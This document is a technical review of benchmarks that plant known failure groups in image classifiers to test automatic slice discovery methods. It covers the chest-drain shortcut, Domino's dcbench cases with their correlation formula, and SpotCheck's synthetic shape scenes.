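# Benchmarks with planted failure groups for testing automatic slice discovery

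## What slice discovery is and why it is tested on planted failures

Slice discovery is the task of searching a classifier's data for groups of related examples on which the classifier performs badly. A classifier is a program that learns from examples that people have labelled to sort inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into fixed categories. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy on examples held back from training, and a good average can hide a small group on which it is wrong half the time. A slice is a set of examples that share a characteristic, such as photos of zebras with people. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a trained classifier and labelled data, but no list of characteristics to check, and returns candidate slices on which the classifier underperforms.

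Researchers often test slice discovery methods by planting a failure. They train a classifier so that it fails on a subgroup they have labelled, withhold those labels from the method, and check whether the slices it returns include the subgroup. They plant the failure because nobody has a full list of the groups on which an ordinary classifier fails.

### The chest-drain example

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a neural network trained to read chest X-rays using CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's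 mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. He then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score the network separately on patients with and without them.

The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 on those with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors were already treating. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

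### The formal problem

CXR14 had no column recording drains. With one, anyone could have found this failure by comparing the two groups in a few lines of code. Slice discovery is for cases like this, where the characteristic that matters is visible in the input but missing from the records.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the problem the formal statement that much later work builds on. Each example has an input X and a true label Y. For each slice there is also a membership variable S, which equals 1 for examples inside the slice and 0 for the rest. Write h for the trained classifier and ℓ for a measure of performance on which higher is better, such as accuracy. The classifier shows degraded performance on the slice if

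E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε.

In words, average performance inside the slice is lower than average performance outside it by more than a margin ε. The right margin depends on the application. In their tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues measured performance by accuracy and used a margin of 10 points.

A slice discovery method takes the classifier h and a set of labelled examples, and returns a list of slicing functions. Each function takes an input and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the proposed slice and 0 otherwise. The method succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one slicing function picks out examples that mostly belong to it. The chest-drain case has two true slices, collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. A classifier that treats the drain as a sign of disease tends to miss cases in the first slice and raise false alarms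 in the second.

The inequality doesn't require the members of a slice to have anything in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that as a separate requirement called coherence, under which the members must share a concept that a person can understand. Without coherence the problem would be trivial, because a slicing function has access to the label and could return 1 whenever the classifier's answer differs from it. That slice would show the largest possible gap in accuracy, but a developer would learn nothing new from it.

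Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare the slice with the whole population, whereas Domino compares it with the examples outside the slice. The population includes the slice, so the gap is smaller. If the slice makes up a fraction p of the data, the gap to the population is (1 − p) times the gap to the rest. The difference hardly matters for a rare slice, but for one that covers half the data, a 10-point gap on Domino's definition is a 5-point gap on theirs. They also explain why slice discovery methods use held-out data. A deep network fits its training examples almost perfectly, so its few errors there are little help in predicting where it will fail later.

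### How most methods work

Raw pixels are a poor basis for grouping images because two photos of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Most methods therefore start from embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Inputs that the network treats as similar have nearby vectors. The embeddings can come from the classifier under test or from a separate network, often CLIP. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions and places images and text in one embedding space, so a photo of a dog lies near the words for it.

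*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The method embeds the data, in some cases compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions, groups them with a clustering algorithm, and ranks the groups by how badly the classifier does on them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tried a basic version in 2019. They ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the network's internal features for the pneumothorax cases and picked two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a person who looked through both would have had a fair chance of spotting the difference. The same method did little to separate out degenerative joint disease in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where it made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

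Examples with similar embeddings don't always fail in the same way, so later methods also use the model's errors when clustering. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced along with their formal statement, fits a statistical model in which each slice has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. Such a slice tends to contain one kind of mistake, such as healthy lungs classified as collapsed. A weight in the model sets how much labels and predictions count relative to position in the embedding space. Raising it makes the errors within a slice more uniform but the images less similar.

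These methods can find real failures. Olesen and colleagues ran their own method on pneumothorax classifiers and recovered the reliance on drains. They also tried it on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and it led them to a shortcut based on heart monitor cables, which they believe nobody had reported. Among X-rays of patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images they checked in the worst slice showed such cables, compared with 10% in the best slice.

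Some recent methods cluster something other than a general-purpose embedding, or do not cluster at all. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photo of a lesion, and then classify the image from those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts that the classifier got wrong. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language and vision-language models to describe possible failures in words, then tests whether errors become more frequent as images fit a description better.

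### Why error rate cannot serve as the score

Developers need a way to compare the many available methods. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) identifies two flaws in the simple approach of measuring how often the classifier errs on the slices a method returns.

A random set of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, even though the images may have nothing in common. By error rate alone, it would nearly always rank above a coherent slice, which usually includes some images that the classifier gets right.

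A slice can be coherent and have low accuracy even when the classifier does well on the group it seems to represent. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors can return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. The slice looks coherent because every photo in it shows a zebra with people, and accuracy on it is zero. A developer would conclude that the classifier cannot handle zebras with people and might pay for more such photos, when the group may need no repair. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this problem in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a study with 15 participants. The number of images in a slice that matched a participant's description did not reliably indicate whether the classifier really did worse on images of that description.

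People can also judge the slices by looking at them, as most early evaluations did. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues apply Domino to a standard image classifier that they used to detect cars. One slice that Domino returned consisted of photos taken from inside a car, which is a plausible weakness, but another had no visible theme. Such judgements are subjective and slow to collect. More seriously, a viewer sees only the slices the method returned and cannot tell which ones it missed.

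Yu and colleagues want to score coherence without known subgroups. They argue that such subgroups are only as good as the annotations that define them, and that a failure outside the annotations goes uncounted. Their measure, manifold compactness, links each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and divides the number of links that stay inside the slice by the number of examples in it. Their objection is fair, but they supported the measure by comparing it with labelled slices from dcbench, a benchmark associated with Domino. Across four methods, compactness and the label-based score gave the same ranking for two of the three types of failure, and differed only in the order of second and third place for the remaining type. The credibility of compactness therefore depends partly on labelled slices, and the measure does not account for slices that a method fails to return.

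### Where known subgroups come from

A proper score therefore has to compare the returned slices with subgroups known in advance. The chest drain labels are a poor basis for such a test because they are unreliable. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the collapsed lungs in their test set, but in another sample from the same collection, the annotations used by Olesen and colleagues showed drains in less than 50% for both men and women. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, inspected five images by eye and found that three showed a drain that an automatic labeller had missed.

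The failure also varies from one classifier to the next. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-type models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and five of them did better on images with drains. One of the five was MedCLIP. When Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MedCLIP's image features, they measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than the one from 2019. Even with perfect drain labels, the classifier may fail on other groups that nobody has listed, and a method that correctly returned one of those groups would be scored as wrong.

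Researchers get their known subgroups from three sources. Eyuboglu and colleagues create them by subsampling real photographs. They take a dataset with many recorded attributes and leave out examples until a classifier is likely to learn a false association. For instance, they select celebrity portraits so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appear together. A classifier trained on these portraits to detect neckties then makes mistakes on people who wear glasses but no tie. Other versions make the subgroup rare in the training data or give many of its members wrong labels. This approach keeps the variety of real images and produces many test cases, but the classifier may also have weaknesses that weren't planted.

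Plumb and colleagues remove that doubt by using only synthetic images. Their framework, SpotCheck, draws simple scenes of squares, circles and other coloured shapes, and the classifier is trained to detect whether a square is present. Because they chose every feature that can vary, they can verify that the classifier fails only on the intended combinations. They can then count how many returned slices match no failure, which they could not do with real photographs. The scenes are unrealistic, however, so the results need a separate check on photographs.

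Other researchers take their subgroups from existing datasets for robustness research, the study of classifiers that keep working when familiar patterns break. Zhang and colleagues name Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++ as the usual choices. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and the labelled exceptions are the slices to find. Reusing these datasets saves labour and makes results comparable across papers. But most were not designed for slice discovery, and Eyuboglu and colleagues note that robustness benchmarks tend either to label only a few slices or to come without a model that is known to fail on them. Johnson and colleagues add that methods tested this way only have to rediscover errors that people had already annotated.

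Zhang and colleagues also tried to label failures that nobody planted. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on more than 12,000 images and pooled the mistakes. Three senior researchers sorted the mistakes into 42 described types, and annotators spent 1,500 person-hours matching individual mistakes to those types. The team then replaced every other mistaken prediction with the correct answer, so that the test contained only failures of the 42 types.

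## Building test cases from labelled datasets: Domino's framework and dcbench

Eyuboglu and colleagues defined their slices with annotations from existing datasets, so they did not have to label failures by hand. Datasets often include details about each example that a classifier does not have to predict, and these details can define slices. The researchers generated 1,235 test cases from four such datasets, using trained classifiers. Several hundred of the test cases can be downloaded from dcbench, a collection of benchmarks for tasks such as cleaning data and finding slices.

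Each test case, called a slice discovery setting, consists of a labelled dataset, a model, and labels that mark which examples belong to each planted slice.

### From a dataset to a test case

Each test case starts with a base dataset that has either a class hierarchy or detailed metadata. In ImageNet's hierarchy, 1.2 million photographs fall into 1,000 narrow classes that belong to broader ones, so a photo of a motorcycle is also a photo of a vehicle. CelebA's metadata covers 40 attributes, such as whether the person is wearing lipstick, for each of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits. The medical cases come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays annotated for 14 conditions, and from 12-second electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity, in which the classifier must detect seizures.

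The builders then choose a target, which the classifier will learn to predict, and a slice variable, which defines the group on which it should fail. In one dcbench case, the target is food and the slice is hay, because ImageNet's hierarchy counts animal feed as food. Every slice comes from a category that people already use, so Eyuboglu and colleagues can treat it as coherent without asking anyone to judge the images.

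Next, the builders sample from the base dataset so that, in the sample, the chosen group is scarce, breaks a common pattern or has many wrong labels. A number called α sets how severe the problem is.

Domino's framework trains a new classifier on each sample. For photographs and X-rays, the classifier is ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, trained for up to ten passes through the data. It starts from random weights, so it learns the task only from the distorted sample. The EEG cases use a different network designed for signals over time.

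Training on a distorted sample doesn't guarantee the intended failure, so the framework's last step is to check each case, which is valid only if the model's accuracy is more than 10 points lower inside the slice than outside it. The slice discovery method then uses a validation set to produce slicing functions. Evaluators apply these functions to a separate test set and compare the results with the slice labels using precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice.

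### Rare, correlation and noisy-label slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues based their types of failure on earlier work and a survey of 13 documented cases. They attributed seven of the cases to a misleading correlation, five to a group that was rare in the training data, and one to bad labels.

A **rare slice** is a subclass that makes up between 1% and 10% of its class. Training reduces the average error over all examples, and a handful of examples barely affects the average, so the network may never learn to classify them. The survey includes hip-fracture detectors that did badly on cervical fractures, which were uncommon in the X-rays used for training. In the hay case, α is 0.0171, so about 17 of every 1,000 food photographs show hay. The slice is an even smaller part of the whole dataset, which also contains non-food photographs. One of the data files for this case has 9,044 rows. If half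 of them were food, about 77 would be hay.

A **correlation slice** involves an attribute C that is correlated with the target Y. The classifier may learn to predict Y from C, and it then makes mistakes where the two disagree, so the slice is the set of examples with C ≠ Y. The correlation coefficient between C and Y is α (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always agree), which the builders set between 0.2 and 0.8. In one surveyed failure, melanoma classifiers came to rely on the surgical ink that dermatologists often use to mark suspicious spots before photographing them.

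A **noisy-label slice** is a subclass in which the builders mislabel each example with a probability between 1% and 30%. The one surveyed example is a classifier for malformed heart valves. Its training labels came from automatic rules, which can repeatedly mislabel the same kind of patient.

A slice with noisy labels can pass the ten-point check even if the classifier recognises its images as well as any others. The framework assumes that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, which suggests that the false labels appear in all three. If a classifier identifies the true class of 90% of images, both inside and outside the slice, and 30% of the labels inside are false, its predictions match the recorded labels on only 66% of the slice (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The slice then passes the check with a gap of 24 points. At a flip rate of 10%, the gap would be 8 points,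 and the slice would fail the check unless the false labels had also harmed training. A developer would want to know about the false labels, but would need to correct them, whereas a rare slice calls for more data.

Assuming a single distribution also excludes some failures that matter in practice. The survey includes pneumonia detectors that performed worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. A setting can reproduce the misleading correlation behind such a failure, but its test images come from the same source as its training images.

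### Sampling for a chosen correlation

To build a correlation slice, the builders have to work out how many examples of each kind to draw. Suppose the sample has n examples, of which n_Y are positive for the target, n_C have the attribute, and n_11 are positive for both. If the target and the attribute were unrelated, about n_Y × n_C / n examples would be positive for both. The correlation coefficient r measures how far the actual number exceeds this, relative to the standard deviations s_Y and s_C of the two variables:

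r = (n_11 − n_Y n_C / n) / ((n − 1) s_Y s_C).

Setting r to the desired value α and solving for n_11 gives

n_11 = α (n − 1) s_Y s_C + n_Y n_C / n.

The other three counts follow by subtraction. Of the remaining examples, n_Y − n_11 have only the target, n_C − n_11 have only the attribute, and the rest have neither.

In a sample of 1,000 portraits, suppose half the people wear neckties, half wear glasses, and the desired correlation between the two is 0.6. With no correlation, 250 people would wear both. A yes-or-no variable with mean μ has standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 when μ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.6 therefore requires 0.6 × 999 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 150, more people who wear both. The sample needs about 400 people with both, 100 with only a necktie, 100 with only glasses and 400 with neither.

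The correlation slice is the 200 people who wear glasses or a necktie but not both. A classifier that predicted neckties from glasses alone would be right about the other 800 people and wrong about all 200. In a balanced sample like this one, the slice makes up (1 − α)/2 of the data. It shrinks from 40% at the weakest setting, α = 0.2, to 10% at the strongest, α = 0.8, while the shortcut's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

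The appendix to *Domino* wrongly gives the standard deviation as μ(1 − μ), which is the variance; it should be the square root of that. Anyone who followed the printed formula would use 0.25 in place of 0.5 for each variable and get an excess of 37 people. The sample would then have about 287 people with both a necktie and glasses, 213 with only a necktie, 213 with only glasses and 287 with neither. Its correlation would be 0.15, a quarter of the target, and a classifier that used only glasses would be right 57% of the time. Across the whole range of target correlations, from 0.2 to 0.8, the true correlations in balanced samples would run from 0.05 to 0.2. They would be even weaker if either variable were unbalanced.

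It is unclear whether the published settings contain this error. The dcbench code for slice discovery problems loads and scores finished cases but does not include the sampling step. Eyuboglu and colleagues also released a software package with tools for evaluating methods, but its release alone does not show whether their sampling code took the square root. Users can check a correlation case themselves by reconstructing the attribute from the target labels and the slice labels, which show where attribute and target disagree. They can then compute the correlation in the test set and compare it with α.

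Even with the right formula, some correlations are impossible. If half of 1,000 people wear neckties but only 10% wear glasses, at most 100 can wear both. For a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 140 people with both, and therefore minus 40 with glasses alone. The highest possible correlation with those proportions is about 0.33. To go higher, the builder has to bring the two proportions closer together by drawing more people with glasses or fewer with neckties. Eyuboglu and colleagues allow for this by letting the builder choose the proportions, and they mention those of the original dataset only as one option.

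### Planted slices that do not fail

The ten-point check is less strict than it sounds when a setting has more than one slice. In their appendix, Eyuboglu and colleagues define all examples with C ≠ Y as one slice, but in the chest-drain example they count each kind of disagreement as a separate slice. A check on the combined group can pass even though the classifier does well on half of it.

In a hypothetical example using the sample of 1,000 portraits, the classifier usually reports a necktie only when it detects both a necktie and glasses.

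| Group | People | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie and glasses | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Necktie only | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Glasses only | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Neither | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 864 | 86.4% |

Accuracy is 70% on the 200 people in the two disagreeing groups and 90.5% on everyone else, so the combined slice easily passes. Yet the classifier is more accurate on people with glasses only than it is overall. It would be correct for a method to leave this group out, but a scorer who treated it as a separate planted slice would record a miss.

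Yu and colleagues found slices of this kind in the public dcbench cases. Many cases had more than one planted slice, and the classifier was more accurate on some of those slices than it was overall. They don't explain why, and the invented case shows only one possible cause. They kept only the worst-performing slice in each case. This makes the test fairer, but their scores can't be compared directly with scores averaged over every planted slice.

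### Simulated models

Trained classifiers may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. If a method returns one of these instead of the planted slice, the benchmark scores it the same as any other miss.

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore made a second set of cases with simulated models, which they call synthetic models. For each example, they draw a predicted probability at random from a beta distribution (an adjustable distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1), without using the image. The example's true label (positive or negative) and slice label (inside or outside the slice) determine which of four beta distributions they use. Errors outside the slice are spread at random, so they are unlikely to form another recognisable group.

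The distributions fix the model's sensitivity, the share of positive examples it gets right, and its specificity, the share of negative examples it gets right. Both are 0.4 inside the slice. Outside it, both are 0.75 for photographs and 0.8 for X-rays and EEG recordings. Because the two rates are equal, they are also the expected accuracy, whatever the mix of positive and negative examples.

These cases are harder than the large gap in accuracy suggests. If 100 of 1,000 photographs belong to the slice, the model should make about 60 errors inside it (60% of 100) and 225 outside it (25% of 900). Only 60 of the 285 errors, or 21%, are in the slice. A method that picked ten errors at random would find about two slice members on average. If the slice had only ten photographs, it would contain six of about 254 errors, and the same random choice would usually find none. To do better, a method has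 to find a region of the embedding space where errors are more frequent.

Simulated models have no internal activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, so they cannot be used to test methods that cluster the classifier's own features. They also have the same chance of error for every member of a slice, whereas a real classifier that relies on glasses might miss thin wire frames more often than heavy black ones.

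The failures are also unusually severe. A model with 40% accuracy inside the slice does worse than guessing, which would give 50% on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy in the slice is 35 points lower than on the rest of the data for photographs and 40 points lower for medical data, while the minimum gap required for trained classifiers is 10 points. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that methods often score higher with simulated models, which they attribute partly to the larger gaps and partly to the absence of unlabelled slices. The two sets of cases differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributes.

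### How many cases there are, and of what kind

Eyuboglu and colleagues generated 1,235 settings with trained classifiers and 1,603 with simulated models. The table gives the count for trained classifiers first, followed by the count for simulated models in brackets.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 (197) | 520 (520) | 287 (394) | 984 (1,111) |
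| Chest X-rays | 15 (55) | 176 (352) | 30 (55) | 221 (462) |
| EEG recordings | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 30 (30) |
| All | 202 (262) | 706 (882) | 327 (459) | 1,235 (1,603) |

Photographs make up 80% of the 1,235 settings, so they dominate any overall average. Correlation slices in photographs make up 42%, so a method that succeeded only on those would still have a 42% success rate. EEG settings make up 2% and barely affect the average. The mix of slice types also differs from the survey of 13 documented failures. Noisy labels explain one of those failures but make up more than a quarter of the settings, while rare slices explain five but make up about a sixth. Separate scores for each slice type and each kind of data are therefore more informative than the overall average.

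The settings also overlap. One version of the dcbench documentation shows 20 rare-slice cases, all from ImageNet. Ten have food as the target, and their slices include beverages, alcohol and wine, each a subset of the one before. A method whose embedding represents drinks well is likely to do well on all three. The three EEG settings that Eyuboglu and colleagues illustrate, one for each type of failure, all use young patients as the slice. The 1,235 settings therefore provide less independent evidence than 1,235 unrelated failures would.

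### What dcbench contains and leaves out

The public release is smaller than the set in *Domino*, and sources disagree about its size. Yu and colleagues count 886 cases: 520 correlation slices from CelebA, and 118 rare slices and 248 noisy-label slices from ImageNet. By that count, the release has all the correlation slices in photographs, lacks 59 of the rare slices and 39 of the noisy-label slices, and includes no medical data. The dcbench documentation shows a list of 1,023 cases. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes dcbench as having 1,235 models and reports results on X-rays and EEG recordings as well as photographs, which matches the full set in *Domino*. Two papers that report scores "on dcbench" may therefore have used different cases.

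According to dcbench's *Tasks*, a page of the documentation, each slice discovery case has seven components:

- the classifier's predictions on the validation set, with the true labels
- its predictions on the test set, with the true labels
- the slice labels for the test set
- the classifier's activations
- the trained classifier itself
- the images
- CLIP embeddings of the images

Because the activations and CLIP embeddings are already computed, a researcher can try a new clustering algorithm without running a neural network. Each case also includes a short description of the target, the names of the slices, the type of failure, the value of α and the number of slices a method may return, which is five in the hay case. The code describes α as a parameter of the AUC metric, but in the listed cases it is clearly the strength of the planted failure. To score a method, the package matches the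 returned slices to the slice labels by image and reports precision-at-10, precision-at-25 and AUC.

The package has slice labels only for the test set, which fits the framework, since a method must find the slice without being told which examples belong to it. Yu and colleagues describe the validation set's slice labels as an input to slice discovery methods. Taken literally, this would give methods the answer. The description is probably loose wording, because their own algorithm uses only the images, the true labels and the classifier's errors.

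None of the seven components records which images the classifier was trained on or what labels they had. Most methods don't need this information because they work from the validation set. But Wang and colleagues' method groups mistakes by the training examples that influenced them, and computing that influence requires at least a sample of the training data. The omission also makes noisy-label cases hard to audit, because users cannot compare the labels used in training with the original ones.

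The components also do not include simulated predictions, so a researcher who wants to rule out unlabelled slices has to generate these predictions using the published sensitivity and specificity. For medical cases and new pairs of target and slice, the researcher has to repeat the whole construction, including the correlation formula, which is missing a square root.

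## Rendered images in which every failure is known: SpotCheck

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues introduced SpotCheck in *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images* (2022) to count the mistaken slices that a method returns, which Domino's photographs do not allow. In that workshop paper and a longer version revised in 2023, they tested methods on simple scenes that a program generates from a short list of options.

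### Why an incomplete list hides false discoveries

Suppose a method returns five slices and one of them matches the planted slice. The other four could be real weaknesses that nobody knew about, or random collections of errors. Calculating the false discovery rate, the share of returned slices that match no real failure, therefore requires a full list of the classifier's failures.

Even well-studied datasets lack such a list. One common test uses a classifier that was trained on CelebA to recognise blond hair and does badly on blond men. Plumb and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of such a classifier's internal features and noticed another weak group, blond women playing sports. The classifier's average confidence that these women were blond was only 50%. If a scorer had labels only for blond men, a method that reported this group would be marked wrong.

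Many evaluations avoid the problem by ignoring unmatched slices. Konforti and colleagues, for example, take each known slice, find the returned slice that matches it best, and measure precision-at-10 on that pair. The other returned slices don't affect the score, whether they are insightful or meaningless, even though a developer still has to look through all of them.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to judge such findings on natural data. On two public benchmarks for language models, a search program called SliceLine found groups of questions with error rates of 55–57% and 85–93%. A separate audit repeated its measurements on held-out data and confirmed none of the question characteristics it tested. One characteristic had an apparent effect of 0.36 in the data used for the search but only 0.05 in the held-out data. The drop suggests the search exaggerated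 the effect, but it does not prove that the true effect is zero.

Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with unlisted failures by simulating the model. SpotCheck keeps a trained network and simplifies the images instead.

### Drawing the scenes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, had already used generated images to test saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. They made 12 kinds of image and chose the labels so that a network would have to reason in a particular way to predict them. The network was almost always right on new images of each kind, so they took the intended reasoning as the correct answer when they graded the highlights. SpotCheck also generates images so that the correct answer is known, but there the correct answer is the set of groups on which the network fails.

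The classifier's task in SpotCheck is to say whether an image contains a square. Each image is 224 pixels wide and high, and everything in it comes from this list:

| Part of the image | Attribute | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Colour | White | Grey |
| Background | Texture | Solid | Speckled noise |
| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Present | No | Yes |
| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Size | Normal | Small |
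| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Colour | Blue | Orange |
| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Texture | Solid | Vertical stripes |
| Square only | Number | One | Two |

To create a dataset, the program starts with a background and a square and adds one to three of the other objects at random. It then selects six to eight attributes to vary, always including whether each object is present. For every image, the program chooses between the two values of each varying attribute with equal probability and leaves all other attributes at their defaults. It places the objects at random without overlap.

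In one of Plumb and colleagues' examples, six attributes vary: the background texture, the presence, colour and texture of the square, and the presence and colour of some text. Each attribute has two possible values, which gives 64 combinations. An absent square has no visible colour or texture, and absent text has no visible colour, so these combinations produce only 30 visibly different kinds of image. With eight varying attributes, there are 256 combinations.

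### Defining the blindspots

Plumb and colleagues use the term "blindspot" for a slice on which the model underperforms. In SpotCheck, a blindspot is the set of images that share a particular combination of five to seven attribute values. In the dataset with squares and text, one possible blindspot is the set of images with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. This combination has five values, because the presence of the square counts as one. Requiring the text to be orange would add a sixth.

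A blindspot can also depend on whether the square is above or below the middle of the image. The program calculates this after placing the objects, so it is not one of the six to eight varying attributes.

Each additional value in a blindspot's definition roughly halves the number of images it covers. A blindspot with five values covers about 1 image in 32, and one with seven covers about 1 in 128. If a method does worse on more specific blindspots, SpotCheck therefore cannot separate the effect of the longer definition from the effect of having fewer images.

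Each test case has one to three blindspots. Plumb and colleagues plant them by giving the wrong label to every blindspot image in the training and validation sets. For example, a blindspot image that contains a square is labeled as not containing one. They train a ResNet-18, the same type of network that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for photographs, and test it on images with correct labels.

Because the test labels are correct, a disagreement with one is always a real error, which may not hold for Domino's noisy-label slices.

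Plumb and colleagues checked that their classifiers had learned the intended failures. Accuracy was about 99% outside the blindspots and close to zero inside. With a single blindspot defined by seven values, such a classifier would still be right on about 98% of all images, so its average accuracy would give little hint of the problem. With three blindspots of five values each, the average would be about 90%.

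An accuracy of 99% outside the blindspots does not rule out another failure. A group defined by seven values makes up less than 1% of the images, so the classifier could get the whole group wrong and still reach 99%. But there are at most 256 combinations of attribute values, so a researcher can measure accuracy on each one and find any such group. This would not catch every failure, because the positions of the objects also vary and a classifier might, for instance, do badly on squares near the edge. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that one could define endless other properties of this kind. Their list of failures is therefore complete for the attributes they chose, and the high accuracy elsewhere means that any other failures affect few images.

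### When two lists describe the same failures

Even when every image on which a classifier fails is known, there can be more than one way to divide those images into slices. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with two independent attributes, X and Y, each with two equally common values. Suppose X is whether the image contains a circle and Y is whether the background is grey. The classifier fails whenever there is a circle, a grey background or both.

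| Image | Classifier | Planted slice | Slice the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle on white | Fails | Any circle | Circle on white |
| Circle on grey | Fails | Any circle | Any grey background |
| Grey, no circle | Fails | Grey without a circle | Any grey background |
| White, no circle | Works | None | None |

In total, the returned slices contain exactly the same images as the planted slices. Both sets correctly describe the classifier's failures, and a developer could use either.

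The method nevertheless gets a discovery rate of zero. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the returned slices cover with enough precision and recall. All the images in "circle on white" belong to the planted slice "any circle", but they make up only half of it. "Any grey background" is divided equally between the two planted slices, so its precision is 50% for each, which is too low to count towards either. The method therefore covers half of one planted slice and none of the other. Plumb and colleagues calculate this rate with thresholds of 100% for precision and recall, but the 80% thresholds in their experiments also give zero.

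A planted list is ambiguous if a method could return a different, equally accurate list and score lower for it. With only two attributes, nearly every list of two or more slices is ambiguous. The only exceptions are lists of two slices that differ in both attributes, such as "circle on white" and "grey without a circle".

To prevent ambiguity, Plumb and colleagues require any two blindspots in the same test case to have different values for at least two attributes that both definitions mention. If only one attribute differed, a method could reasonably combine the two blindspots, for example by merging "orange striped square with text" and "blue striped square with text" into "striped square with text". With two differences, any single description that fits images from both blindspots also includes images that the classifier gets right.

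They also require each definition to describe a possible image. A blindspot cannot specify both a blue circle and no circle, so any definition that mentions a circle's colour must also say that a circle is present. This makes the rule on disagreements harder to satisfy. Two blindspots with circles of different colours both include a circle, so if their definitions match on everything else about the circle, they must also disagree about another part of the image.

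### What the constraint costs

Each new blindspot has to disagree enough with all the earlier ones. A test case with more blindspots therefore needs more varying attributes and longer definitions. The earlier blindspots also limit what the next one can be, which makes the choices less random. Plumb and colleagues chose six to eight attributes and five to seven values per blindspot because any combination of these numbers can satisfy both rules and still leave some variety.

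As a result, every blindspot in SpotCheck is small, usually no more than about 3% of the images. SpotCheck never produces a much broader weakness, such as a classifier that fails on every image with a grey background.

The rule also excludes overlapping blindspots, which occur in practice. Plumb and colleagues looked at a classifier trained to detect neckties in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It did badly on ties without people and on ties with cats, which they describe as a subset of the ties without people. A developer might want to know about both. SpotCheck never puts one blindspot inside another, so a method's score doesn't measure how well it would handle such a pair.

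### Other ways to plant a failure

In an appendix, Plumb and colleagues report testing less extreme measures than mislabeling every image in a group. They used 50 test cases that they had kept separate from their main experiments, and counted a test case as a success only if the classifier learned all of its intended blindspots.

| Treatment of the blindspot images in training | Successful cases |
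|---|---|
| Every label wrong | All |
| Each label flipped with 50% probability | 36 of 50 |
| Each label flipped with 30% probability | 5 of 50 |
| No images from the blindspot | 0 of 50 |

The result at 30% was probably poor because most of the labels are still right. If 70 of 100 similar images have the correct label, a classifier does best by giving the correct answer for all of them. At 50%, the labels in the blindspot contain no information about the answer. The classifier may then rely on what it has learned from similar images outside the blindspot, which would explain why the intended weakness still did not appear in some cases.

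In the tests, the classifiers found squares in the missing group about as often as in other images, because they could apply what they had learned elsewhere. A network that has seen orange squares, striped squares and speckled backgrounds in many combinations can probably recognise an orange striped square on a speckled background, even if it has never seen one.

Eyuboglu and colleagues flipped at most 30% of the labels in Domino's noisy-label slices. That rate rarely produced a failure in SpotCheck, so some of Domino's slices may have passed the ten-point check only because some test labels were false. The comparison is indirect, since photographs are harder to classify than coloured shapes, and false labels may mislead a network more easily when it is trained on photographs. Restoring the original test labels and measuring accuracy again would settle the question.

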